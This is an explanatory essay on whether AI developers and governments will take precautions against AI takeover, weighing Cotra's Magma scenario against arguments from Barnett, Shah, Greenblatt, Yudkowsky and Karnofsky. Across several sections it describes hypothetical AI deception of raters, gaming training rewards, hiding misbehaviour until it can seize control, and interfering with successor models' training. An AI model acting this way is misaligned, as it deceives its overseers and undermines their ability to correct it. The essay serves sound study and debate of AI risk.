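# Will AI developers and governments take safety precautions? The evidence, and whether forecasts should assume minimal safety effort

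## What a minimal-safety baseline is

A minimal-safety baseline is the assumption that developers of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will take only basic and obvious precautions against losing control of their systems. The developers who matter most here are frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. Many forecasts of catastrophe from AI depend on some version of this assumption, often implicitly. Critics think that companies and governments will do much more.

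The forecasts concern transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines this as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by doing, unaided, everything that human scientists do to develop the technologies behind such a transition. It could also qualify by doing the work of most full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people. It need not be conscious, and it may lack many human abilities. Automated research matters most for forecasts of catastrophe because such systems could also speed up research on AI.

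A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model attempts tasks, and they adjust it towards whatever scored well, which may differ from what they had in mind. The extreme consequence is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans against their will. Most misalignment is far less serious. For example, a customer-service model that gives out false information about a product is misaligned in a sense.

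A minimal-safety baseline is a simplifying assumption that holds human precautions at a low, easily described level so that a forecast of AI takeover can focus on the technology. Whether takeover happens also depends on how people test AI systems, whether they stop when a test goes badly, and how much safety research they have funded beforehand. Any forecast therefore assumes something about these precautions, even if it doesn't say so. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Karnofsky lists the future size of the safety field and how seriously people will take the risk among the uncertainties that may explain why estimates range from about 1% to about 99%. He handles these uncertainties with a similar simplification called nearcasting, which supposes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's and then asks how that picture might be wrong.

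### Three assumptions

The standard example comes from Ajeya Cotra, at the time a researcher and grant-maker at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions all hold:

- Racing forward: AI companies try aggressively to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the point at which those models could defeat all of humanity combined if they were so inclined.
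- Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far: one particular way of training models, applied to larger models and harder tasks, eventually yields systems that can advance frontier science on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies put substantial effort into making models behave safely in day-to-day situations, but are not specially vigilant about takeover and take only the most basic and obvious actions against it.

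The assumption about human feedback is a claim about technology. The recipe combines methods companies were already using in 2022. A model learns to predict text and other data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then practises a wide range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to software to business advice, while human raters and automatic scores reward good results. Cotra thought the idea that this would scale was plausible enough to examine, and did not defend it further.

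Racing forward and naive safety effort are both assumptions about behavior. They are separate, since a company could race while spending heavily on protection against AI takeover. But pausing at a dangerous level of capability is a precaution, so a forecaster who assumes minimal precautions will usually also assume that nobody pauses.

### The safety work at Magma

Cotra illustrated the argument with a hypothetical company, Magma, which trains a single model, Alex, to do any work that a scientist could do from a desk with a computer. Magma's leaders do not want Alex to lie, steal, break the law or promote extremism, and they want it to meet acceptable standards of safety and ethics before they release it.

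The safety work runs in a loop. Human raters reward Alex for ethical and helpful conduct and penalise it for harm or deceit, while researchers monitor the training. If the researchers find that Alex answers a certain kind of question deceptively, they form a hypothesis about what would stop it. They can write training cases that give Alex an explicit chance to deceive and penalise it for doing so, broaden the training cases enough to cover the problem implicitly, or instruct the raters to punish deception more heavily. They then retrain Alex with the new cases, the new rewards or both, and use opportunities to deceive that they kept out of training to test whether the deception has stopped. They keep monitoring Alex and repeat the process if the problem returns or a similar one appears.

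This was broadly how companies already improved the safety of their commercial products. Several refinements still count as naive in Cotra's sense. Magma can hire more thoughtful raters and give them more time. It can also tell Alex explicitly not to cheat, or require it to justify its choices. In adversarial training, staff construct situations that tempt the model to misbehave and penalise it when it does. The naive category excludes techniques that developers had not yet used successfully on leading models, such as giving feedback on a model's internal computation instead of its actions, or advanced methods that let humans supervise systems that know more than they do.

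The loop eventually works as intended, and Magma's researchers can't set up any test in which Alex behaves deceitfully, illegally or harmfully. This is behavioural safety, meaning that the model acts acceptably in every situation its developers can observe and test.

The scenario ends in takeover because training rewards whatever looks good to the raters, who make mistakes. A system capable of frontier science would understand how Magma trains it and what its raters believe, and would sometimes see that a welcome falsehood scores better than the truth. Each correction changes which behaviour scores best, but Alex keeps seeking the best score, which Cotra called playing the training game. The harm is limited while humans remain firmly in control. After release, huge numbers of copies speed up research until people can judge only crude outcomes, such as whether profits are rising, and at some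 point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. If Alex has come to want something other than reward, freedom from human control probably serves that too. If Magma catches a premature attempt and penalises it, Alex is likely to learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Each of these steps is open to challenge. Cotra wrote that she was not confident in the argument and that the story in its exact form was very unlikely to come to pass. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky, then her manager, saw a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the research field working on the problem barely grows and produces no highly surprising insight. The baseline therefore specifies only how much effort people put into safety, and two forecasters who share it can still give very different estimates of the danger that remains.

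Cotra said that she made the two assumptions about conduct "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of takeover kept turning into conversations about how people would respond to warning signs. She set that topic aside to work out what would happen without special measures, and therefore what safety work has to accomplish. Karnofsky was to relax the assumptions in later essays.

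She added the qualification that if companies really do race, the assumption of naive effort could turn out "effectively accurate", because the least cautious companies would get ahead. Evidence that most developers are careful therefore does not quite answer her if one careless developer can take the lead, since the industry's average level of care would then be a poor guide to the safety of the leading systems.

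### How much effort, and against what

Arguments about the baseline often conflate three quite different situations. In the first, a company makes no safety effort at all and sells whatever comes out of training. Hardly any forecast needs to assume this, because a model that abuses its users or deletes a customer's code is a poor product. The second is naive safety effort, which is Magma's position. The company works, possibly a lot, on misbehaviour that its staff can see, but takes only obvious steps against takeover. In the third, a company goes well beyond the obvious, with large teams and original research, but does so against some other danger, such as misinformation, prejudiced speech or criminals' use of the model. That work may be worth doing, and some of it may happen to help prevent takeover, but it may also leave the risk of takeover about where Magma would have left it.

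A large safety budget refutes the claim that a company makes no safety effort, but not the claim that it makes only a naive effort, because that claim already assumes substantial spending on everyday safety. Testing the second claim requires knowing what the company spends the money on.

Karnofsky's story of a stumble into catastrophe shows how observers could mistake a fall in incidents for progress on safety. Companies in the story train their early models out of giving false, toxic or evasive answers. The incidents become rarer, and some people celebrate, saying that "the market takes care of it". Later, more capable systems fake research data and break into bank accounts. The companies respond much as they did before, and incidents become rarer again, but this time the systems have learned not to get caught. Karnofsky's point is that a company could not tell from the fall in reported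 incidents alone whether its systems had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

### Three uses of a baseline

A writer can put the same baseline to different uses, and each use is open to different objections.

In a thought experiment, such as the story of Magma, the baseline isolates a mechanism. Showing that real companies take more precautions than Magma does not refute the story, just as pointing to a car's brakes does not refute a calculation of how far it would roll without them. Relevant objections address the mechanism, for example by questioning whether training would favour a model that does whatever its raters will score highly over an honest one.

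A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated assumption is true. Cotra's "more likely than not" is conditional on all three of her assumptions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) made his forecasts conditional on the level of political will. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* describes five situations, from the most political will to the least. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled advance. In Plan B, the United States government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company, with limited computing power, and Plan E has almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

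Greenblatt's 75% is the probability of takeover in a world where hardly anyone works on the problem. An overall estimate would also have to account for how likely that world is. If companies do more, the 75% may still be correct, but it will describe a situation that did not happen. His worst-case estimate is ten times his best-case estimate, which shows how much a forecast can depend on the assumed level of effort, at least in one researcher's judgment.

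A prediction is a stronger claim, because its author expects the described conduct to happen. *AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters at the AI Futures Project, is a prediction. In it, companies automate AI research in 2027, which sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in progress as AI systems improve AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario followed the team's "best guess". The companies in such a scenario show as much care as its authors expect, so evidence about real companies counts directly for or against it. His team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a wish list and not another prediction, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

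Much of the disagreement over minimal-safety baselines is about their use as predictions. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, called the prediction "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" and found it, mostly unstated, in many stories of AI catastrophe. He thought it was false because he expected society to regulate AI broadly and increasingly strictly as powerful systems spread and fears of losing control grow, as it has regulated many earlier technologies. He did not claim that the rules would be good, and he worried more about hasty regulation than about no regulation. People who think the baseline is close to the truth reply that competition will put pressure on every developer, and that much of what is called safety work will address visible faults. Both sides can accept that companies will do some safety work. They disagree about whether customers,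 public fear, research and law will produce precautions against AI takeover in particular. They also disagree about whether these precautions will arrive in time, whether they will bind the least careful developer as well as the most careful, and whether they would work on a system that has learned to pass its tests.

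## The case that substantial precautions will come by default

People who expect substantial precautions think governments, companies and researchers will respond to the dangers of advanced AI as these become apparent, without a push from the small community that already worries about AI takeover. Matthew Barnett made a detailed case for this in his November 2023 essay on the social response to AI risk. President Joe Biden had just issued an executive order on AI safety, and Barnett took it as a clear sign that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserves.

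### The assumption of an inattentive humanity

In the stories that assume what Barnett called an inattentive humanity, society either notices the danger too late or notices it and does little. Governments pass no substantial safety rules, and the only hope is that a few safety researchers accomplish a feat that changes the whole situation.

Barnett thought this assumption made sense in the older picture of AI. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI takeover, described a small team in a basement using a new insight to build a program smart enough to reprogram itself. He expected the resulting intelligence explosion to take weeks or hours. In 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AI, no event after which everybody would know, and know that others knew, that it was time to act. In this picture, governments would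 have little reason to regulate academics and hobbyists whose work had no visible effects. By 2023, however, large companies were selling AI to the public, and Barnett considered the basement scenario very unlikely, at least as Yudkowsky literally described it.

Some writers no longer assumed that AI would be developed in a basement, but still expected the public to pay little attention. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, imagined people forgetting serious AI incidents as quickly as oil spills. Stefan Schubert replied that a new and fast-improving technology would alarm them more. Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point. Besides Biden's order, there had been an AI safety summit in Britain, a congressional hearing, a statement in which leading scientists warned of extinction, and an open letter calling for a pause. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely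 affected the economy. Barnett also inferred from the timing that the reaction was prompted by impressive language models rather than by effective altruists, members of the philanthropic movement where much of the early concern about AI arose.

That last inference is shaky. The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter and the Center for AI Safety organised the statement on extinction, and both work to reduce risks of this kind. Language models may have made the public willing to listen, but much of what the public heard came from people who were already worried. We therefore can't tell from the events of 2023 how much society would have done without those people. Some of the response also hasn't lasted. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order after returning to office, although according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* he was likely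 to restore some of it.

### Why governments might look for deception

Governments that pay attention to AI risk can still adopt useless rules. Barnett had asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that is robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing because that serves some other aim. Magma's safety work is weak against this kind of deception. Barnett said governments might not worry about deception at all, or might be quickly reassured by superficial tests. He gave three reasons to doubt that either would happen.

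Barnett argued that people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts, so officials need not understand deceptive models themselves if they ask someone who does. But he also gave an example of the United States Congress taking a problem seriously and still writing part of the law badly. In 1998, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act with strong support from both parties. The act was meant to stop piracy, but it made bypassing digital locks illegal even where the copying itself broke no law. Some critics say that this discouraged research on cryptography around the world.

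Barnett's argument relies most on his expectation that AI capabilities will increase continuously and noticeably over years, which would give people time to learn the risks of individual models, demonstrate how they fail and study the failures. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who had founded Mechanize, a company that works to speed up AI, returned to this point in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers will get only one try, because their methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with humanity. Barnett and his co-founders replied that there is a long continuum between a powerless system and an unstoppable one. They gave the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same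 middle region, where people can observe problems and correct course.

Barnett's remaining reason is that people naturally care about not being killed by AI. This is hard to dispute, but people also care about other things, such as wealth and medical progress, and may accept some danger to get them.

### The forecast

Barnett put a probability of 60–90% on the United States adopting, before 2035, AI safety regulations that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He gave examples of what those requirements could be:

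- testing the model rigorously in a simulation
- getting the model "drunk" by modifying its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then interrogating it in diverse circumstances
- asking a separate "lie detector" model to evaluate its answers
- applying the best available mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for hidden motives
- creating many slightly different copies of the model, in the hope that an honest one will expose deception by the others

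He did not claim that any of these would be foolproof. His forecast is about what the law will require, and it could come true without the danger changing much. In Cotra's scenario, Magma already tests Alex with opportunities to deceive that it kept out of training, so a rule that required only simulated tests might require little more than naive safety effort. A rule that required developers to search a model's internals for hidden motives would go further, because Cotra does not count feedback on a model's internal computation as naive safety effort.

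Whether precautions come in time also depends on when advanced AI arrives. In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett gave about 2045 as his median date for AI that speeds up world economic growth tenfold, which would give rules adopted in 2034 about a decade to mature. In the *AI 2027* scenario, companies automate AI research in 2027, so the same rules would come seven years too late. Two forecasters could therefore accept Barnett's 60–90% estimate and still disagree about whether to assume minimal precautions when advanced AI arrives.

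Other forecasts are roughly compatible with his, but the questions differ. Barnett posted his prediction as a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists it at 82%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 45% chance that the United States will, before 2035, require developers of some AI systems to undergo checks for global catastrophic risks by accredited evaluators. That question does not mention deception. The gap suggests that forecasters consider some kind of rule about deception much more likely than compulsory outside inspections.

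Barnett himself acknowledged that governments might act aggressively but design the rules so badly that they barely change the chance of extinction. He also thought alignment might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, though he saw no strong evidence for this. If deception did prove extremely hard to catch, he expected researchers to find that out by building deceptive models and trying to detect them, and regulators to adapt as the evidence grew. The problem he thought society might leave unsolved was long-term value drift, in which the values of AI systems move over time far from anything people chose.

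By April 2024 Matthew Barnett was more worried about too much regulation. He wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts, that the default social response to AI "will likely be strong". He argued that society overregulates technologies far more often than it underregulates them, and he found it difficult to name even one that was clearly underregulated. Ryan Greenblatt suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. He also suggested AI itself, because a foreign power might steal a model able to speed up AI research. Greenblatt's examples weaken the historical argument where catastrophic risks are concerned, because a society can regulate most products too heavily and still neglect a rare but catastrophic danger.

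### Fixing problems as they appear

Rohin Shah, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has put more trust in the people who build the systems. In August 2019, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans, even if the people then focused on humanity's long-term future did not intervene further. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* describes the number as extremely rough and as his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account. It excludes slower ways of losing control, such as gradually ceding the economy to AI systems, which Shah thought possible. It also depends partly on technical hunches, including one that more capable systems will be easier to interpret, so it should not be read as a 90% chance that developers take good precautions.

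Shah's main reason, however, did concern precautions. If progress is gradual, any AI failure that causes extinction will probably come after less severe ones. Shah expected researchers to learn from those earlier failures and fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. He gave the example of fairness, which researchers studied extensively after someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept deploying AI in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. The example is good evidence that researchers respond to a fault they know about and can tolerate while they work on it. If an AI conceals its aims, however, researchers may not know about the fault, and it may be too harmful to tolerate.

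Shah had considered deception, and thought nearly any route to extinction would involve it. He would be very surprised if nobody had noticed such deception earlier, in a case that did not end in extinction. But he admitted he had no particular argument to rule out researchers mistaking it for an ordinary malfunction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks something like this is the likely outcome. According to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, in Shah's newsletter, MIRI thinks the problem is so hard that trial and error will produce only solutions that appear to work.

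Barnett and colleagues cite the history of language models as evidence that trial and error works. They argue that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed those problems in later versions. This improvement counts against predictions that ordinary methods would fail early. But it doesn't settle the dispute with MIRI, because Magma's staff would have seen the same improvement in Alex. Researchers would need evidence about why a model behaves well to tell the two cases apart.

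Speed could also defeat a policy of fixing things as they break. In 2019, Shah said that if an AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more, though he had little confidence in that number. In an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, he expected progress to remain smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. But during an intelligence explosion, labour would grow so quickly that progress would be very fast in calendar time. Barnett's argument depends on progress being gradual in calendar time, since legislatures and inspectors need months or years to act.

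Shah still did not expect catastrophic misalignment by default, though he thought it plausible enough to justify a significant effort. He told Wiblin that companies do care about safety, but that outsiders who want more safety work would do best to treat them as apathetic. A model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change made for safety can unpredictably interfere with others. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time, even if its staff want more. Shah advised outsiders to explain exactly what they want and why it won't damage anything else.

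### Externality or ignorance

A common reason for expecting too little precaution is that AI creates an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Barnett objected to a report that described AI companies this way. He wrote that AI has externalities like any technology, but its developers would also die if humanity went extinct. In his view, it is unclear that they would have any incentive to race dangerously if they were fully rational and knew all the relevant facts.

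He thought the main problem was ignorance. Nobody can easily predict what will happen as AI spreads through society over decades, so developers may act unwisely without being selfish. The distinction affects policy because a tax, or regulation that works like one, can correct an externality by making developers pay for the harm they impose, but reducing ignorance requires research into how AI is likely to develop and affect the world.

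Shah had made a similar argument in 2019. AI Impacts asked him whether competition would push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures, and he somewhat disagreed. He argued that nuclear weapons deter because their owner can threaten the other side, whereas an AI catastrophe would also destroy whoever caused it. He would be "a bit worried" if the United States and China each believed that the first to build human-level AI would win everything. Even then, he expected the prospect of extinction to make them noticeably more careful, and he doubted that such a race would have a finish line.

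A developer that shares in a loss has less incentive to be reckless, but it bears only a small part of the total. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a precaution costs a company $100 million in delay and lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that the company's leaders would pay $10 billion to save themselves and everyone close to them. The precaution is then worth $10 million to them (0.001 × $10 billion), a tenth of its cost, so they would skip it if they acted only out of self-interest. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at just $1 million, the same precaution is worth about $8 trillion to humanity.

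If the precaution lowered the risk by 10 percentage points instead, it would be worth $1 billion to the leaders, and they would pay for it. They break even at one percentage point. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for large, well-understood risks than for small ones, and it gets weaker if delay also makes the company miss a chance to win a very valuable market. He could reply that the benefits of AI also spill over to other people, so developers may also have too little reason to hurry. That is true of AI as a whole, but a cheap, useful precaution is still just as worth taking.

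Barnett's own later position shows that someone can know the arguments about extinction well and still favour speed. In the same forum comments, he called human extinction a credible but small risk, and compared AI with the invention of agriculture, which destroyed one way of life and brought prosperity. "I am happy to take that trade," he wrote. He acknowledged that humanity as a whole is not making that trade, because few people develop AI. He also acknowledged a large financial stake in his views, but said he had formed them before he could profit much from them. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he justified acceleration largely by the medical and economic benefits he expects for billions of people alive today.

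Barnett's limits on acceptable risk are not unusual. In 2024 he wrote that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if that meant raising the probability of extinction by 40 percentage points. But people who understood the risk equally well could still disagree about how much to accept, and those who would refuse the trade have no direct say in it. Even where ignorance is the only problem, developers who underestimate a danger will take too few precautions until somebody corrects them. Barnett's reply to the externality argument therefore supports a forecast of substantial precautions only if the evidence arrives in time, so it depends on his expectation that progress will be slow and visible.

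### What "by default" can mean

Precautions could come by default through ordinary training, market demand or familiar regulation, and these have different implications for a minimal-safety baseline.

Ordinary training might be enough to produce an aligned system, if developers label data as well as they can and use existing models to help. In April 2024, Barnett thought that alignment would probably be "somewhat easy" because GPT-4 already seemed more ethical than many people, even in strange thought experiments that were unlikely to have been in its training data. He argued that judging an action is usually easier than producing it, so people could supervise a model slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to help align the next. Greenblatt replied that when researchers tried a chain of this sort, with weaker models supervising stronger ones, it helped on chess puzzles but not at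 all in training a model to score ChatGPT's answers.

If ordinary training is enough to align AI, companies could make only minimal safety efforts, as the baseline assumes, and the takeover forecasts built on that baseline would still be wrong. Evidence that alignment is easy and evidence that developers are careful both make takeover less likely, but only the evidence about developers counts against the baseline.

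Market demand would encourage precautions because an unsafe product would be a worse product. Barnett has argued that companies usually give customers what they want or lose out to competitors, and that markets and regulation will shape the values of AI systems more than developers' own values will. He expects this to continue as systems become more general, because he doubts that there will be a distinct "first" general AI built to suit its makers' own preferences. He also concedes that the high cost of training concentrates the industry in a few companies, which makes it harder for a rival to displace a bad company. Market demand also encourages only the kinds of safety that customers can recognise.

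Familiar regulation, such as liability law, safety standards and compulsory audits, could cover dangers that customers never see and bind careless companies as well as careful ones, but it is also the slowest to arrive. Shah told Wiblin that AI able to automate research should speed up alignment work about as much as capabilities work, provided companies devote the computing power to it, because the two kinds of research will be so similar. He was much less sure that it would speed up governance, which needs different skills and whose practitioners may not want to use AI for it. He said that finding ways to make governance faster was one of two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

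## The case that precautions will stay close to minimal

People who expect minimal precautions against AI takeover mostly accept that developers care about safety. They think developers will do enough safety work to sell their models and will see little reason to go further. Cotra gave reasons to think this could happen, though she did not predict it. Other writers have added arguments about public reactions, investors and competition.

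### When a model is safe enough to sell

Cotra pointed out that some safety problems, such as encouraging users to harm themselves, prevent a company from selling a model. Once ordinary training had removed these problems, the model would be commercially and politically viable, even if it would seize control given the chance. A company that cared a great deal about ethics but had never worried about AI takeover might then think it responsible to release the model.

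This matters only if the training that removes visible faults leaves the danger of takeover in place, which Barnett doubts.

Cotra also doubted that the people in charge were worried enough to go further. Many machine learning researchers thought takeover was unlikely and fairly easy to prevent. Whenever a model did something unintended, its developers would train it not to and count the better behaviour as progress. Many executives either seemed to agree or had views unclear to her. She based this on informal conversations in or before 2022, so it is weak evidence of what executives believe now. She also knew researchers inside the companies who shared her concern and were working on safer ways to train models.

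Many safety researchers hoped that companies would push ahead until their models became dangerous and then slow down. But Cotra expected that if enormously powerful AI could be built, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. Researchers have also built formal models of this pressure. Cotra thought people around the world might coordinate to be more careful, but only after a lot of preparation, and more easily if they agreed about the danger. Disagreement among researchers therefore makes a race more likely, and it also makes each company less careful.

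A company could spend billions on safety and still fit this description if none of the money went towards preventing AI takeover in ways that customers don't demand.

### What a model learns from being caught

Barnett and Shah expect developers to learn from early failures what to fix. Cotra thought the model and its developers could both learn the wrong lesson from the easiest response to a failure.

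Suppose Magma's staff catch Alex trying to bypass the company's security. They penalise the attempt, search old records for similar behaviour and retrain Alex as usual. Cotra expected this to greatly reduce the misbehaviour that staff can detect. But Alex could avoid the penalties either by giving up on seizing control or by making no attempt that humans might later discover and punish. A quick, successful coup would bring no penalty, because the humans would no longer control the rewards. The training therefore doesn't favour giving up over waiting. If Alex learns to wait, it will still aim to seize control, but Magma will no longer see the misbehaviour that warned of this.

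Researchers would find fewer problems over time in either case, so Cotra feared that optimists and pessimists could cite the same results for years. No experiment would obviously settle the dispute, because researchers can't safely put a model in a situation where it really could overthrow civilisation. People would also have strong reasons to interpret the results optimistically, because the same models might be curing diseases and a country that held back could fall behind economically or militarily.

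Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said an AI that wanted power might do best by being as helpful and honest as possible, because people would keep putting it in charge of more things. Wiblin objected that the company might replace a patient model with a new one that did not share its aims. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the model a deadline. It might then interfere with its successors' training to make them more like itself, which he thought was one of the main things humans should watch for. Patience is therefore less attractive to a model that expects its developer to retire it in a few months.

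The argument also assumes that punishment affects when a model acts on its goals but not the goals themselves. If penalties also weaken those goals, fixing problems as they appear could work. Besides punishing the model, a company could keep the misbehaving version to study and delay its next release until it understood the cause. But that takes time and may not visibly improve the product, so a company making a naive effort would probably skip it.

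People might also not realise that a warning sign came from AI. Many business customers use models under agreements that require the developer to delete every conversation. Karnofsky said that if an AI caused a disaster using an employee's login, investigators might blame the employee, and nobody would have the records to correct them. He called this an AI Chernobyl that we never notice. Keeping the records is technically easy, and he suggested compromises such as storing them securely for a limited time or offering customers extra usage if they share some data.

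### No fire alarm

Even when everyone can see a warning sign, people may wait for somebody else to react. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicted that this would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. He argued that people don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while they check how others are reacting, and the others are doing the same. A fire alarm is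 weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky thought AI would produce many warning signs but none that everyone would accept. People could dispute the significance of any achievement short of AGI, because experts could conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned more about chess than about how close AGI was. Inventors also misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

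He didn't think AI experts were any better at this. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers, in which those asked when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years, while others asked the same about every task gave 44 years.

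Yudkowsky therefore expected respected scientists to keep dismissing the danger until the end. He thought there was a significant chance that a secret project would give outsiders little sign of AGI before it arrived, as the Manhattan Project gave little sign of the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. He thought any earlier public panic would be coincidental, perhaps prompted by a Hollywood film, and about fairly trivial dangers.

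He also doubted that a warning would make incompetent institutions competent. His example was a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit number. If thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, he would not expect the country to fix the system, because a country capable of fixing it would not have built it that way. He called this the law of continued failure. Air pollution, as Karnofsky recounts it, is a counterexample. People noticed it, disliked it and passed laws, and it fell. But they had decades to react, and Karnofsky fears that they won't with AI.

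Barnett replied that the fire-alarm argument belonged with the older picture of a small team in a basement. This is a good reply to the Hiroshima scenario, because companies now sell access to very capable models, but it is a weaker reply to the rest of the argument. The students in the experiment could all see the smoke, and Yudkowsky also described a future in which alarming results appear in public at an increasing pace while experts continue to disagree.

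Public attention to AI since 2023 counts against some of Yudkowsky's predictions, because it followed real advances and included warnings of extinction, not just of trivial dangers. He had also suggested that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. Chatbots began to seem smart to people while many experts still thought AGI was years away, so the public had more warning than he expected.

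But people still disagree about how close AGI is. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, experts became more sceptical of short timelines during 2025, then in early 2026 many suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that large language models were the route to AGI. In January 2026, the writer Robin Sloan declared that AGI had already arrived (quoted in Willison, 2026).

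Some people do react to events after years of hearing arguments. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face affected a long-time reader of the forum LessWrong. The reader had found Yudkowsky's arguments convincing in 2022 but had done little about them, and had remained sceptical deep down until the incident. This is only one person, who already knew the arguments well, but it suggests that a dramatic event can partly serve as an alarm.

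The fire-alarm argument supports a minimal-safety baseline only if precautions depend on people agreeing that AGI is near. Barnett can reply that precautions don't require such agreement. Governments have regulated many technologies without knowing how far they would develop, and they can require tests for deception while experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. Agreement matters more for precautions, such as a long pause, that would sacrifice a lot if AGI is decades away. Companies can also fund a great deal of safety research without taking a position on timing, so large safety budgets don't refute Yudkowsky's argument.

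### Investors and optimists

Some critics argue that a frontier AI company will behave like any other profit-seeking company, whatever its founders intended. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, which come mainly from large technology companies and investors who expect a return. If funders suspect that a developer might refuse to release an expensive model for ethical reasons, they can support a rival instead. A developer that wants to influence the technology therefore has to pursue profit about as hard as its competitors do, or fall behind.

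The critics' main example is OpenAI. In November 2023, the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board but offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The episode is good evidence that investors and employees can overpower a board, but weaker evidence about precautions, because the board's public complaint was about Altman's candour and not about a dangerous model.

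The investor argument is consistent with any safety work that customers will pay for. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had managed to compete at the frontier while making safety its top priority, which he had once doubted was possible. Part of his explanation was that a company can often get large safety benefits for a small alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. This fits the investor argument, since investors have little reason to object to precautions that require so little sacrifice. The argument would be much weaker if companies repeatedly gave up large revenues or a lead over their rivals to guard against AI takeover, and their investors stayed.

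Critics also think the companies select for optimists. People who believe advanced AI will probably kill everyone are less likely to take a job building it, and less likely to rise to a position where they decide what to release. This could happen without any bad faith. Suppose a hundred equally capable engineers estimate the risk honestly, and those who put it above 20% refuse to work on frontier models. The remaining engineers all put the risk at 20% or lower. They may be careful, but they will choose precautions that make sense given their own estimates.

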